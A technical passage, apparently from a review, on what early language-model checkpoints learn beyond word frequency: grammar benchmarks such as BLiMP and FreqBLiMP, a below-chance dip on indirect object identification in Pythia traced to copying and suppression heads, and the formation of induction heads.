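A model can also use context and still fail the items where frequency misleads. Suppose a model starts with odds of 4 to 1 for "is" over "are", and a plural subject triples the odds of "are". The model still gives "is" the higher probability, by 4 to 3, and gets the item wrong, so its accuracy score shows no effect of the subject.

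### Change distant context and keep the last few words

The way to detect such an effect is to change the context and measure how far the model's scores move. For a context *c*, let

$$d(c) = \log P(\text{are} \mid c) - \log P(\text{is} \mid c)$$

and compare "The keys to the old cabinet" with "The key to the old cabinet". A 5-gram model predicts from the last four words, "to the old cabinet", which are the same in both, so *d* is the same too. If a neural model's *d* is higher after "keys", something more than four words back has influenced it.

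The comparison also cancels any constant preference for the more common verb. In the example above, the odds of "are" to "is" are 3 to 4 after the plural subject. Suppose they are 1 to 12 after the singular subject "key". The model answers "is" both times and scores 50%, but the plural subject raises its odds of "are" ninefold.

A change in *d* shows that distant words affect the model's prediction, but not that the model has identified the subject. A model that ignores word order could raise the probability of "are" whenever a plural noun appears somewhere in the sentence. Reordering the distant words removes that cue. "The keys near the lamp by the old cabinet" takes "are", and "The lamp near the keys by the old cabinet" takes "is", although both contain the same words and end in the same four words. A rule such as "agree with the first noun" would still give the right verb for both, so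 a thorough test also needs sentences in which the first noun isn't the subject.

Wei and colleagues used a version of this design. They filled the subject and verb gaps in 56 sentence frames with 200 nouns and 336 verbs, in singular and plural, to make more than 7.5 million sentences, such as "The cities of chaperones play a long history". Only the subject determines which verb form is right, and each frame occurs equally often with both forms, so a model that ignored the subject would be wrong 50% of the time. BERT was wrong 16.8% of the time, which shows that it used the subject, though in many frames the subject is only a few words from the verb.

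An easier test to build inserts words between the two parts of a dependency. When Warstadt and colleagues compared "that man" with "that nice man", the extra adjective lowered the 5-gram model's accuracy by 35 points on average and the neural models' by only 3 to 5. Placing a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 22 points, but it stayed above chance. The neural models clearly used more than adjacent words, though nearby nouns still caused errors.

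### Use word sequences absent from the training data

A model that had only memorised combinations of words should fail on new ones. Wei and colleagues knew what text their BERT models had trained on, so they could pick out subjects and verbs that had never occurred together in a sentence. On real sentences, BERT's error rate in choosing the verb form was 3.3% for pairs that had occurred together and 8.8% for pairs that had not. On the new pairs, a predictor that used only counts of subject–verb pairs would be wrong 50% of the time, and one that always chose the more common verb form would be wrong 39% of the time. BERT must have learned something about the individual words that carries over to new pairs.

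Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, applied the idea to early checkpoints. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps on a web corpus and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. For each BLiMP pair, they extracted the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast and the words needed to judge it. They searched the training text for exact copies of the phrase or its ungrammatical counterpart. On five phenomena, accuracy reached 80% earlier on pairs with a copy in the text than on pairs without one.

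The delay suggests that the model memorised phrases before learning a general rule, but word frequency could also explain it, because phrases that occur word for word in a corpus tend to consist of common words. Muckatira and colleagues compared their result with 1,000 random splits of the same sizes, which rules out an effect of group size but doesn't equalise word frequency. They also counted a phrase as present if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so some copies may have come after the model already got the pair right. Only six of BLiMP's 67 phenomena met their criteria, which included reaching 80% within the run, and one of those six showed no delay.

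Testing a model on sequences absent from its training data rules out memory of the whole sequence, but the model may still rely on the frequencies of its parts. A new five-word sequence usually contains word pairs that did occur in training, and an n-gram model with backoff will use those. Researchers still need an n-gram baseline to rule out this explanation.

### How grammar scores change during training

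Choshen and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of BLiMP scores with simple predictors over the course of training. They trained four copies of a small, four-layer GPT-2, one larger GPT-2 and two sizes of Transformer-XL, mostly on Wikipedia and books. Their reference models included n-gram models from unigrams to 5-grams and two altered versions of the small GPT-2 that ignored word order. One was a bag-of-words model that averaged over all the preceding words, and the other used only the last five.

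At first, the small GPT-2's accuracy profile was more similar to those of the two order-blind models than to that of any n-gram model. Later the n-gram models, which use word order, became the closer match. By then the five-word order-blind model was also a much worse match than the full bag-of-words model, which suggests that the network was using words from further back. Correlations with the n-gram models peaked early and then declined, much as they do on ordinary text.

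The early order-blind phase fits Michaelov and colleagues' finding that early predictions reflect the topic of a sentence as well as word frequency. The evidence for this phase is not conclusive, because the two order-blind models are neural networks with almost the same design as the GPT-2 they are compared with, so they may resemble it for reasons unrelated to word order.

Unigram frequency does not fully explain even the first measurements. The small GPT-2 did well from the start on 6 of the 8 phenomena that the unigram model solves, but also on 4 of the 8 that the unigram model gets entirely wrong. On another 3 of those, it began at 0% and improved later. A model that would write little except "the" can apparently still use context to choose between two sentences. The two sentences in a minimal pair share most of their words, so a general preference for common words often cancels out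 and a small effect of context can decide the answer.

On some phenomena, accuracy starts high and then falls, in a few cases to nearly zero. Choshen and colleagues examined several of these and found that very simple rules solve some of them. Choosing "he" or "she" over "himself" or "herself" gives a perfect score on one, and choosing "not ever" over "probably ever" is enough on another. An n-gram model easily learns both preferences. The high early score is therefore probably due to frequency matching, and the fall means the network has come to rely on other cues, some of which give the wrong answer on these items.

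Falling accuracy can have other causes. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, found that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 first improved and then got worse on a BLiMP phenomenon involving reflexive pronouns. A model trained on 100 million tokens scored 37.2% on it. When they replaced 0.01% of the training text with synthetic text containing about 30 examples of the construction, the score rose to 72.3%. A shortage of examples evidently contributed a lot to the low score.

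*A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) reports results from 705 checkpoints, in which accuracy on many phenomena drops somewhat after 100 million tokens and then rises again. The shape of an accuracy curve therefore does not show which cue the model is using. Running an n-gram model on the same phenomenon at least shows whether frequency could explain the early score.

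### The same grammar with rarer words

BLiMP's vocabulary is mostly common words. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds all 67 phenomena with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency ranges, with 1,000 pairs per phenomenon in each range. It measures frequency on the Zipf scale, where 3 means about one occurrence per million words and each additional point means ten times as many. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy of seven base models, which were pretrained but not tuned into assistants.

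| Frequency range | Zipf values allowed | Median value | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ("head") | 3.5 to 5.5 | 4.05 | 77.5% |
| Rare ("tail") | 2.4 to 3.2 | 2.85 | 76.9% |
| Very rare ("extreme tail") | 1.2 to 2.2 | 1.85 | 76.0% |

The median very rare word is about 160 times rarer than the median common word, yet accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. The sentences become much less probable, but this happens to both members of a pair. White and Arase also looked up word combinations, such as a verb with its object, in a large corpus of American English. The share that never occurred there rose from 17.7% in the common range to 86.3% in the very rare one, so familiar combinations can't explain why the models stay accurate.

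The results behind the average vary widely between phenomena. Accuracy on one test of passives fell by 14.1 points, from 79.9%. A typical pair with very rare words contrasts "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" with the same sentence using "lolled". To choose correctly, a model has to know that "lug" takes an object and "loll" doesn't, which it will have had few chances to learn. Accuracy rose by 9.1 points on subject–verb agreement with a distracting noun in a relative clause. The relevant information in that test is in the word endings, and rare nouns may distract the model less.

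Some of the decline in accuracy on rarer words comes from the test items themselves. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs, including pairs from eight phenomena chosen because the models had declined on them. For those eight, the speakers could not decide on 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with very rare words. When the models were asked directly about acceptability, their accuracy on the same pairs fell by 6.7 points from common to very rare words. The drop was 4.2 points when White and Arase kept only pairs on which at least two of the three speakers had chosen the intended sentence.

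All of this evidence comes from finished models, most with 7 billion parameters or more. It shows that grammatical choices can become largely independent of word frequency by the end of training, but not when that happens or whether it holds at any early checkpoint. Running FreqBLiMP on early checkpoints would complement the split by frequency but could not replace it, because FreqBLiMP makes both sentences in a pair rarer together rather than setting the rarer answer against the more common one. An early model that failed on the rare words might not have learned those words yet.

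### Weaknesses in BLiMP's construction

BLiMP also allows shortcuts other than frequency. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, object that pairs from one template all have essentially the same structure. In four of the six subject-verb agreement tests, the subject is right next to the verb, so a bigram model can handle it. In the other two, a distracting noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so a model can pass all six tests without any notion of a grammatical subject.

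To show how far such regularities go, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule for each BLiMP phenomenon that refers only to the order or presence of words. The rules averaged 84.35%, more than GPT-2's score, and were perfect on 14 of the 67 phenomena. The result is a serious problem for anyone who treats a high BLiMP score as proof of grammatical knowledge. It is weaker evidence about what models do, and the paper does not claim that models use these rules. The researchers could see the test when they wrote the rules, whereas a language model never trains on BLiMP and, as Choshen and colleagues point out, can only learn shortcuts that also help it predict ordinary text.

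Warstadt and colleagues warn against reading success on one phenomenon as human-like knowledge. Four of their tests concern the choice between "that" and a word like "what" or "who". Models mostly succeed when the wrong sentence lacks a gap that it needs, and fail when it has a gap that it shouldn't have. A model that applied a rule about gaps would succeed in both cases. Mirrored tests like these are useful because a fixed preference for one word that raises the score on one version will lower it on the other.

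The grammar of a few items is also doubtful. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) counts 19 pairs in the human-checked part of BLiMP that the judges rejected, possibly because of dialect. Language models are a poor substitute for those judges because they flag few of the pairs that people reject, and the pairs they do flag tend to be hard for other models. Deleting the flagged pairs would raise scores without making the test more accurate.

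### Frequency matching as knowledge

Frequency matching is arguably a form of learning. A model that follows "these" with a plural noun more often than a singular one has learned a fact about English, since the counts of word pairs reflect the rule, and using those counts is right for text prediction. It is therefore fair to object to calling early behaviour "mere" frequency matching. The tests are still needed, because a claim that a checkpoint has learned subject–verb agreement implies that it will choose the right verb after an unfamiliar subject, or when a distracting noun comes between the subject and the verb. Knowledge of common word pairs does not support that prediction.

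BERT handled subject–verb pairs it had never seen, which memorizing pairs alone can't explain, but it still chose the wrong verb form most of the time when that form was far more common. A frequency effect in an early checkpoint therefore doesn't rule out some knowledge of the agreement rule.

An n-gram model's success doesn't prove that a neural model uses the same cue, and neither does a high correlation with bigram probability. Testing the neural model on items where word-pair counts and the grammatical rule lead to different answers is more informative, and so is changing the training data.

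Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from BERT's training text, then put some back to control how often each verb form occurred. With the count of the correct form held constant, BERT made more errors when the training text contained more examples of the competing form. This establishes that the relative frequency of the two forms affects BERT's choice, which a comparison with an n-gram model could not establish.

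## Why can a model fall below chance on a task while its loss improves?

On a two-choice test, a model with no information about the answer should score about 50%. A score well below that means something systematically favours the wrong answer. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) report that the 160-million-parameter Pythia model scored 31.7% at step 2,000, while its loss on ordinary text was still falling. Word frequency can't explain this score. One cause they identified is a set of attention heads that copy a repeated name from earlier in the sentence, when the head that will later suppress that name does almost nothing.

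### The task and its two scores

The test is indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) devised for *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of the internal workings of GPT-2 small. The model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and has to predict the next word. The correct word is the name that appears only once, which here is "Mary". "John" appears twice, once before the comma and once after it.

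A model's raw score for a token, before the conversion into probabilities, is the token's logit $\ell$. The logit difference is

$$\text{LD} = \ell(\text{Mary}) - \ell(\text{John}) = \ln \frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}$$

The logit difference is zero when the two names are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds of the right name over the wrong one by about 2.7. Forced-choice accuracy is the share of prompts on which the logit difference is positive. It ignores every other token, so a model can score 100% without ever writing either name. The fully trained GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher probability on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

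### The dip

In the released Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, accuracy starts near 50%, falls, and later climbs to nearly 100%. Dahiya and Blondin call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor. It is step 2,000 for the 160-million and 410-million models, with accuracies of 31.7% and 29.3%, and step 1,000 for the 1-billion model, with 36.3%. The mean logit difference at the 160-million model's floor is −0.753, meaning the repeated name is about twice as likely as the right one.

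The dip also appears in other runs and on other sentences. Dahiya and Blondin tested nine more 160-million-parameter runs from van der Wal and colleagues' PolyPythias collection. All nine fell below chance, to between 14.7% and 36.3%, with a mean of 27.7%. With new names and sentence templates, the original model scored 34.2% at its floor. It got only one right out of 34 hand-written sentences with more varied syntax. Choosing the worst checkpoint and reporting its score on the same prompts would exaggerate the dip, so Dahiya and Blondin also picked the floor with one set of names and checked it with another. Both sets gave the same checkpoint.

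Meanwhile, the model's loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000, 2.96 at step 3,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. Very few tokens in ordinary text depend on telling a repeated name from an unrepeated one, so a model can get worse at this task while its average loss improves.

Loss could even improve on the test sentences themselves. When accuracy is lowest, the right name has a mean probability of 1.2% and the repeated name 2.4%. Suppose an earlier checkpoint had given each name 0.1%. The surprisal of the right name would then have dropped from about 10 bits to 6.4, while the choice between the names went from a tie to a wrong answer. Copying names from the sentence makes both of them more likely, but forced-choice accuracy depends only on which is more likely.

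Ordinary output would not reveal the problem either, because the model writes neither name on 98.67% of the prompts when it always picks its most likely token.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same task on the same models, did not describe a dip. It reported that performance generally doesn't decrease once a model has begun to learn a task. That can be true after performance reaches its lowest point, but it leaves out the period before, when the model is doing something systematic but wrong.

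### Why word frequency cannot produce the dip

Dahiya and Blondin balanced the prompts so that each name in a pair is the right answer as often as the wrong one. For every sentence in which John gives the drink, there is one in which Mary gives it. A model that always scores "John" above "Mary" because "John" is more common in its training text will be wrong when John gives the drink and right when Mary does, so its accuracy is 50%, however strong its preference. Dahiya and Blondin also varied which name comes first, so a fixed preference for the first or the last name in the opening clause gives 50% too.

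A 5-gram model does no better on this example, because the last four words, "gave a drink to", are the same in both sentences. The frequency baseline is therefore 50%, and the checkpoint could only score 31.7% by using the names in the sentence. Step 2,000 is about when Pythia models finish moving away from the unigram distribution, so the dip happens as they are starting to use context.

A predictor that raised each word's probability according to how often it had already occurred in the sentence would always choose the repeated name and score 0%. To see how much the repetition matters, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second mention of that name with a third name, so that no name occurred twice. On a set of 800 prompts, this raised accuracy at the 160-million floor from 30.9% to 50.4%, mostly by lowering the score of the name that no longer repeated.

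However, the model does not seem to give a name an extra boost for matching an earlier one. Dahiya and Blondin measured a name's logit when the name appeared at neither mention, at one of them, and at both. Each mention raised the logit, but with both mentions it was about 1.05 lower than the sum of the two separate effects would predict.

### Patching the second mention

To find out where in the sentence the wrong preference arises, Dahiya and Blondin used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state during one run with the state from another. The state here is the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. With the prompt about Mary and John, the method works like this:

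1. Run the model on a source prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", and save the vectors at "Alice".
2. Run it on the original prompt, and overwrite the vectors at the second "John" with the saved ones. In the 160-million-parameter model, Dahiya and Blondin did this in layers 3 to 5.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally, and compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

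At the model's low point, the patch raised the mean logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200. At the end of training, the same patch lowered it from +3.790 to −0.333. The state at the second mention therefore switches during training from supporting the wrong name to supporting the right one.

The first of these numbers may only reflect damage from the patch. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that when a model favours the wrong answer, any patch that damages it can raise the logit difference, because damage tends to even out the probabilities. Here, both patched models end up with a logit difference close to zero, and a random vector of the same length works as well as the one from the Alice prompt. Dahiya and Blondin therefore also put random vectors at other positions.

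| Position and replacement | Change in logit difference at the floor (step 2,000) | Change at the end of training (step 143,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Second mention, from matched prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second mention, random vector | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First mention, random vector | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Right name, random vector | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Word after the first mention, random vector | −0.815 | −4.450 |

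A random vector helped the early model only at the second mention. At the word after the first mention, it strengthened the preference for the wrong name, so general damage isn't enough to improve the model. The patch replaces the whole vector, so it doesn't show which information in that vector does the harm.

### The heads that copy the repeated name

An attention head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, sums the positions' value vectors using those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. The 160-million-parameter model has 144 heads. Dahiya and Blondin replaced their outputs one at a time at the final position, where the model predicts the next word. They kept the 21 heads whose replacement raised both the probability of the right name and its lead over whichever competitor was stronger, the repeated name or a third name absent from the prompt. They then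 fixed this set and tested it on names and templates they had not used to select it.

Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average over many sentences in which no name repeats. An output taken from a single other sentence could carry a name with it, and the logit difference might improve just because that name was introduced. Replacing the outputs with averages raised the logit difference at the floor by 0.804 in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.285 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.381 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

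Some improvement is unsurprising, since the heads were selected for this effect. A fairer comparison uses 200 sets of other heads with similar attention patterns and outputs. In the released 160-million-parameter model, none of those sets changed the logit difference by more than 0.056, while the selected heads changed it by 1.092 on the same prompts.

This evidence doesn't prove that the heads copy a name, so Dahiya and Blondin tested it directly. They replaced only the value vectors that the selected heads read from the first mention, using vectors from a prompt with a different name there, and left the second mention unchanged. In the 160-million-parameter model, the logit of the original name fell by 2.025 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.257. The heads therefore pass on whichever name is at the first mention. If they only boosted a name for being repeated, we would not expect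 the substituted name's logit to rise.

Copying is not harmful in itself. In the released 160-million-parameter model, the same 21 heads eventually become useful as the rest of the network changes.

### The head that later suppresses it

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that helps keep the model from copying the wrong word from context on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This reduces the model's loss overall. On the Mary and John sentence, such heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right answer, "Mary", because other heads are copying that name. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia these heads help. Both names already have high scores when the signal reaches the heads,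 which lower the one that occurs more often. The heads emerge in Pythia between about 2 and 8 billion tokens, or roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000.

Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head whose replacement most reduced the finished model's preference for the right name. In the 160-million-parameter model, this was head 9 in layer 8. They then followed the same head back through the checkpoints.

| Step | Share of attention on the second mention | Direct effect on the repeated name's score |
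|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.7% | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.9% | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.220 |

The head is nearly inactive when accuracy is lowest, and it becomes active as accuracy recovers. That timing fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because many other things change between steps 2,000 and 3,000.

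A transplant gives better evidence. Dahiya and Blondin copied this one head's parameters from the final checkpoint into the checkpoint at the floor and left everything else alone. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, and accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. As a share of the distance between the floor and the finished model, that is

$$\frac{0.849 - (-0.753)}{3.790 - (-0.753)} \approx 35\%$$

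The corresponding transplants recovered 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together recovered at most 11% at any of the three sizes, so transplanting mature parameters does not help much in general. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the early head's output by 16, accuracy rose only to 36.3%, so the output was not simply correct but too weak.

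One head explains only part of the recovery. Without it, the finished 160-million-parameter model still gets 77.7% of the prompts right. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding the mature parameters of the eight heads that most strongly promote the right name raised the recovered share of the gap from 68% to 88%.

### Repetition is readable before the model uses it well

The transplanted head can find the repeated name in an early network, so that network must already contain some trace of the repetition. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026), an earlier workshop version of this work, tested for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's internal vectors. During the dip, the probe was 99% accurate at identifying, at the second mention, whether the name was a repeat, while the study measured 41% accuracy on the naming task.

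Training can account for only about ten points of the probe's 99% score, because the probe already reached about 89% on the model at random initialisation. Untrained attention heads still mix information from earlier positions into later ones, which is probably enough for the probe to detect a repeated name. The 99% score may seem to show that the model has learned to detect repeated names but not what to do about them, but it is weak evidence of what the model has learned unless it is compared with the untrained score.

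Dahiya and Blondin later tested whether the information such a probe finds causes the dip. They fitted a direction in the internal vectors that separates repeated from unrepeated names and removed it at the floor of the dip. Accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. It should have risen if this direction were pushing the model toward the repeated name. Removing random directions barely changed accuracy. The probe had therefore found real information about repetition, but that information was, if anything, slightly helping the model on the task.

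The workshop paper also has a control that may be weaker than it sounds. Patching a position other than the second mention changed the logit difference by exactly 0.000. The matched prompts differ only at the second mention, and in these models the internal state at each position depends only on the text up to that position, so both prompts produce identical states everywhere before the second mention. If the control position came before the second mention, the patch replaced a vector with an identical one and could not have changed the result. The later paper avoids this problem by using random vectors, and it found large effects at other positions.

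### What checkpoints 1,000 steps apart hide

Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the suppressing head's attention to the second mention rises from under 1% to 85%. The released suite has no checkpoints between these steps, so it doesn't show how the change unfolds. If accuracy in the released 160-million-parameter model falls and rises only once, its minimum could also be lower than 31.7% and could lie anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000.

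Dahiya and Blondin retrained the model, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps, and found that its score on the task was lowest at step 2,850. They would have missed this low point on the released schedule, which has checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000 but none in between.

The retrained run also shows the order of events more clearly. Dahiya and Blondin applied the same intervention to a fixed set of copying heads and a fixed set of 15 suppressing heads. The copying heads were already clearly harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint in that comparison, so their effect may have begun before then. The suppressing heads became clearly helpful only at step 6,000.

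The run with the best time resolution has the weakest evidence for copying. Replacing its selected heads raised the logit difference by 0.180, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.362, and the best of the 200 comparison sets did almost as well as the selected one. This run also isn't a copy of the released run. Its floor comes 850 steps later than the released model's recorded floor, but the released model's checkpoints are too widely spaced to tell how much of that difference is real.

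### Other models and tasks

Dahiya and Blondin claim the full account, in which copying heads come first and a suppressing head later, only for the Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. For other models, they have evidence for only parts of it. The two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, fall to 32.3% and 42.0% at step 2,000, and patching the second mention helps then but hurts at the end of training.

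In two separately trained GPT-2 models, the mean logit difference at step 1,500 was −1.475 and −1.741. At that step, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, with its output on a prompt without a repeated name, and the logit difference rose by 1.123 in one model and 1.472 in the other. Replacing the output of the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect. By the end of training, both replacements lowered the logit difference substantially. The suppressing head differed between the models, so the order of development is more consistent across training runs than which head does the suppressing.

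The result for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model is weaker. Accuracy at an early checkpoint was 43.7%, and patching the second mention raised the logit difference by only 0.045, although the 95% interval excludes zero. At the end of training, the same patch lowered the difference by 5.137.

They also tried the Greater-Than task, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17". The score is the probability of two-digit endings above 23 minus the probability of the rest. Patching in the starting year from another prompt improved the score at step 1,000 in all three main Pythia models but reduced it sharply at the end of training. Accuracy at step 1,000 was 32.0%, 55.3% and 26.7%, from smallest model to largest, so the middle model, with 410 million parameters, shows the reversal even though it is not below chance.

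A below-chance score on Greater-Than is harder to interpret than one on the naming task. The balancing argument doesn't apply, because a model with a fixed preference for low two-digit numbers would fail most prompts without using the starting year. Copying would also produce errors, since repeating "23" counts as wrong. The patching results show that the starting year matters, but they don't distinguish between these explanations.

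On a factual recall task, the model reads a fact about one country and then a fact about another, and must repeat the first. Accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000 and ended at 91.7%. An attention head that later lowers the competing answer had almost no effect during the dip. Dahiya and Blondin did not test for copying heads on this task. On subject–verb agreement, patching the distracting noun had a small positive effect at every checkpoint, so early states don't turn from harmful to useful on every task. All of these tests use fairly small open models and highly structured sentences.

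### Why copying might come first

A toy task shows how training data alone could create a dip. Dahiya and Blondin trained two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98% of the examples, the three symbols differed and the right answer was the last one. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first, and the right answer was the middle one. A model that always outputs the last symbol is right on nearly all of the training data but wrong on every exception, so learning that rule lowers the loss while pushing accuracy on the exceptions toward zero. Accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance in all ten runs, but chance was only 1 or 2%, so the fall was much shallower than the one in Pythia.

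In a more realistic experiment, they trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia text and mixed in sentences like the Mary and John example at different rates. They tested the models on names that did not appear in the added sentences.

| Share of added sentences | Accuracy during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | stayed below chance | 28.3% |
| 5% | fell to 45.7% | 90.3% |
| 15% | fell to 46.7% | 91.0% |
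| 30% | no dip | 75.7% |

How often the exception occurs in the data therefore affects whether the model dips below chance and whether it recovers. Below-chance scores can also last beyond a brief early phase. Two further models, trained only on ordinary web text, favoured the repeated name on average for long stretches. After 200,000 and 105,000 steps, neither had developed Pythia's eventual strong preference for the right name.

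These experiments don't show why Pythia learns to copy before it learns to suppress. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once copying has given the model a wrong candidate to suppress, or that the order may come from the training data. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to delay copying during a training run and see whether suppression also develops later.

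## Which early abilities go beyond frequency, and which are hidden from ordinary tests?

The copying heads that push Pythia's score below chance on repeated names already use context when word frequency still explains most of the model's predictions, so an early checkpoint can do more than count words. Researchers can overestimate such a checkpoint, for instance by taking an above-chance grammar score as proof that it has learned a rule. They can also underestimate it by concluding from a failed test that it has learned nothing relevant, since a model a few hundred updates away from solving a task can have the same score as one that is nowhere near.

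### How an induction head works

The clearest early ability that corpus counts cannot explain is continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Transformers do this with induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked through the training of 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. For example, if a story introduces a character called Vela Korrin and each name is one token, an induction head can help the model predict "Korrin" when "Vela" appears again.

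1. In an early layer, a different head looks one position back from every token and records what it finds. The internal vector at "Korrin" now carries the information that "Vela" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head searches for a position whose preceding token matches the current one. The current token is "Vela", so the head puts most of its attention on "Korrin".
3. The head copies the token at that position into the prediction, which raises the logit of "Korrin".

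A bigram table doesn't help here because "Vela Korrin" may never have occurred in the training corpus. The head's procedure works for any two tokens without a stored entry for the pair. It needs two layers because the search in step 2 relies on the record made in step 1.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by showing the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. In the second copy, the model can't use corpus counts or the topic of the text to predict the next token. Guessing at random among the tokens that have already appeared isn't enough either, since with 50 different tokens in the sequence, the guess would be right only about once in 50 tries.

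### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from context by subtracting its loss at the 500th token of a text from its loss at the 50th. The difference is below 0.15 nats early in training. It rises to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stays there for the rest of training in both small and large models. Induction heads form in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form them, never gain much from context.

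During this window, the models' predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* change in a way that suggests copying in particular. They get much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Many things change at once during training, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture to let each head match on the previous token directly, which makes a second layer unnecessary. With this change, even one-layer models gained from context, and deeper models gained earlier than usual. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads at test time eliminated almost all of the gain. They did not run this test on their full-size models, where the evidence is mostly correlational.

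The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens doesn't carry over to other projects. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size *B* (sequences per update) and the context size *C* (tokens per sequence), and fitted a formula for the number of updates *U* at which the heads begin to form:

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

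Doubling the batch size means the change happens after about 23% fewer updates but about 55% more tokens, so you can't determine when it happens from steps or tokens alone. The n-gram phase had the same problem. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986.

For Pythia's batch and context sizes, the formula predicts that copying from context begins after about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. That is between the point where the predictions are closest to the unigram distribution (about step 256) and the point where their correlation with bigrams peaks (about step 1,000). If the formula is right, the models begin to copy while their average predictions are still becoming more bigram-like, so a high correlation with bigrams at step 512 or 1,000 doesn't mean that the model ignores everything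 but the last word.

The formula is a rough guide, though. Olsson and colleagues used about a million tokens per update in sequences of 8,192 tokens. For that setup the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, which is several times too early. Their sequences were longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues tested, and Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise, not the whole change. The repeated-sequence test takes little compute and can check directly whether a particular checkpoint has induction heads. Few public suites have checkpoints early enough to show the heads forming. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the earliest OLMo checkpoints were saved after 4 billion tokens of training.

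### What the training data contributes

Induction heads don't store corpus counts, but corpus statistics affect whether they form. Aoyama and colleagues varied how many training sequences contained a repeated word pair, and found that more repetition made the heads stronger but didn't make them appear earlier.

They then generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, controlling how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it again. Across 60 models, having the same successor mattered more than reappearing often. No induction heads formed when a repeated token had the same successor only 10% of the time, however often tokens reappeared. The heads did form when tokens reappeared only 10% of the time but had the same successor in at least 30% of those cases. Both kinds of text can contain the same total number of repeated pairs, so the heads evidently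 form only when the repetition is reliable enough.

### Whether copying leads to broader in-context learning

Copying "Korrin" is a narrow skill. In-context learning usually means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, as when a model reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" and answers "Cairo", a word the prompt doesn't contain. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, including tasks like this one. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that pass the random-sequence test and also help translate between English, French and German. Another such head matched lines of the same type, putting about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier lines. These examples show that one head can both copy and handle more abstract tasks, but not that a model has to learn copying first.

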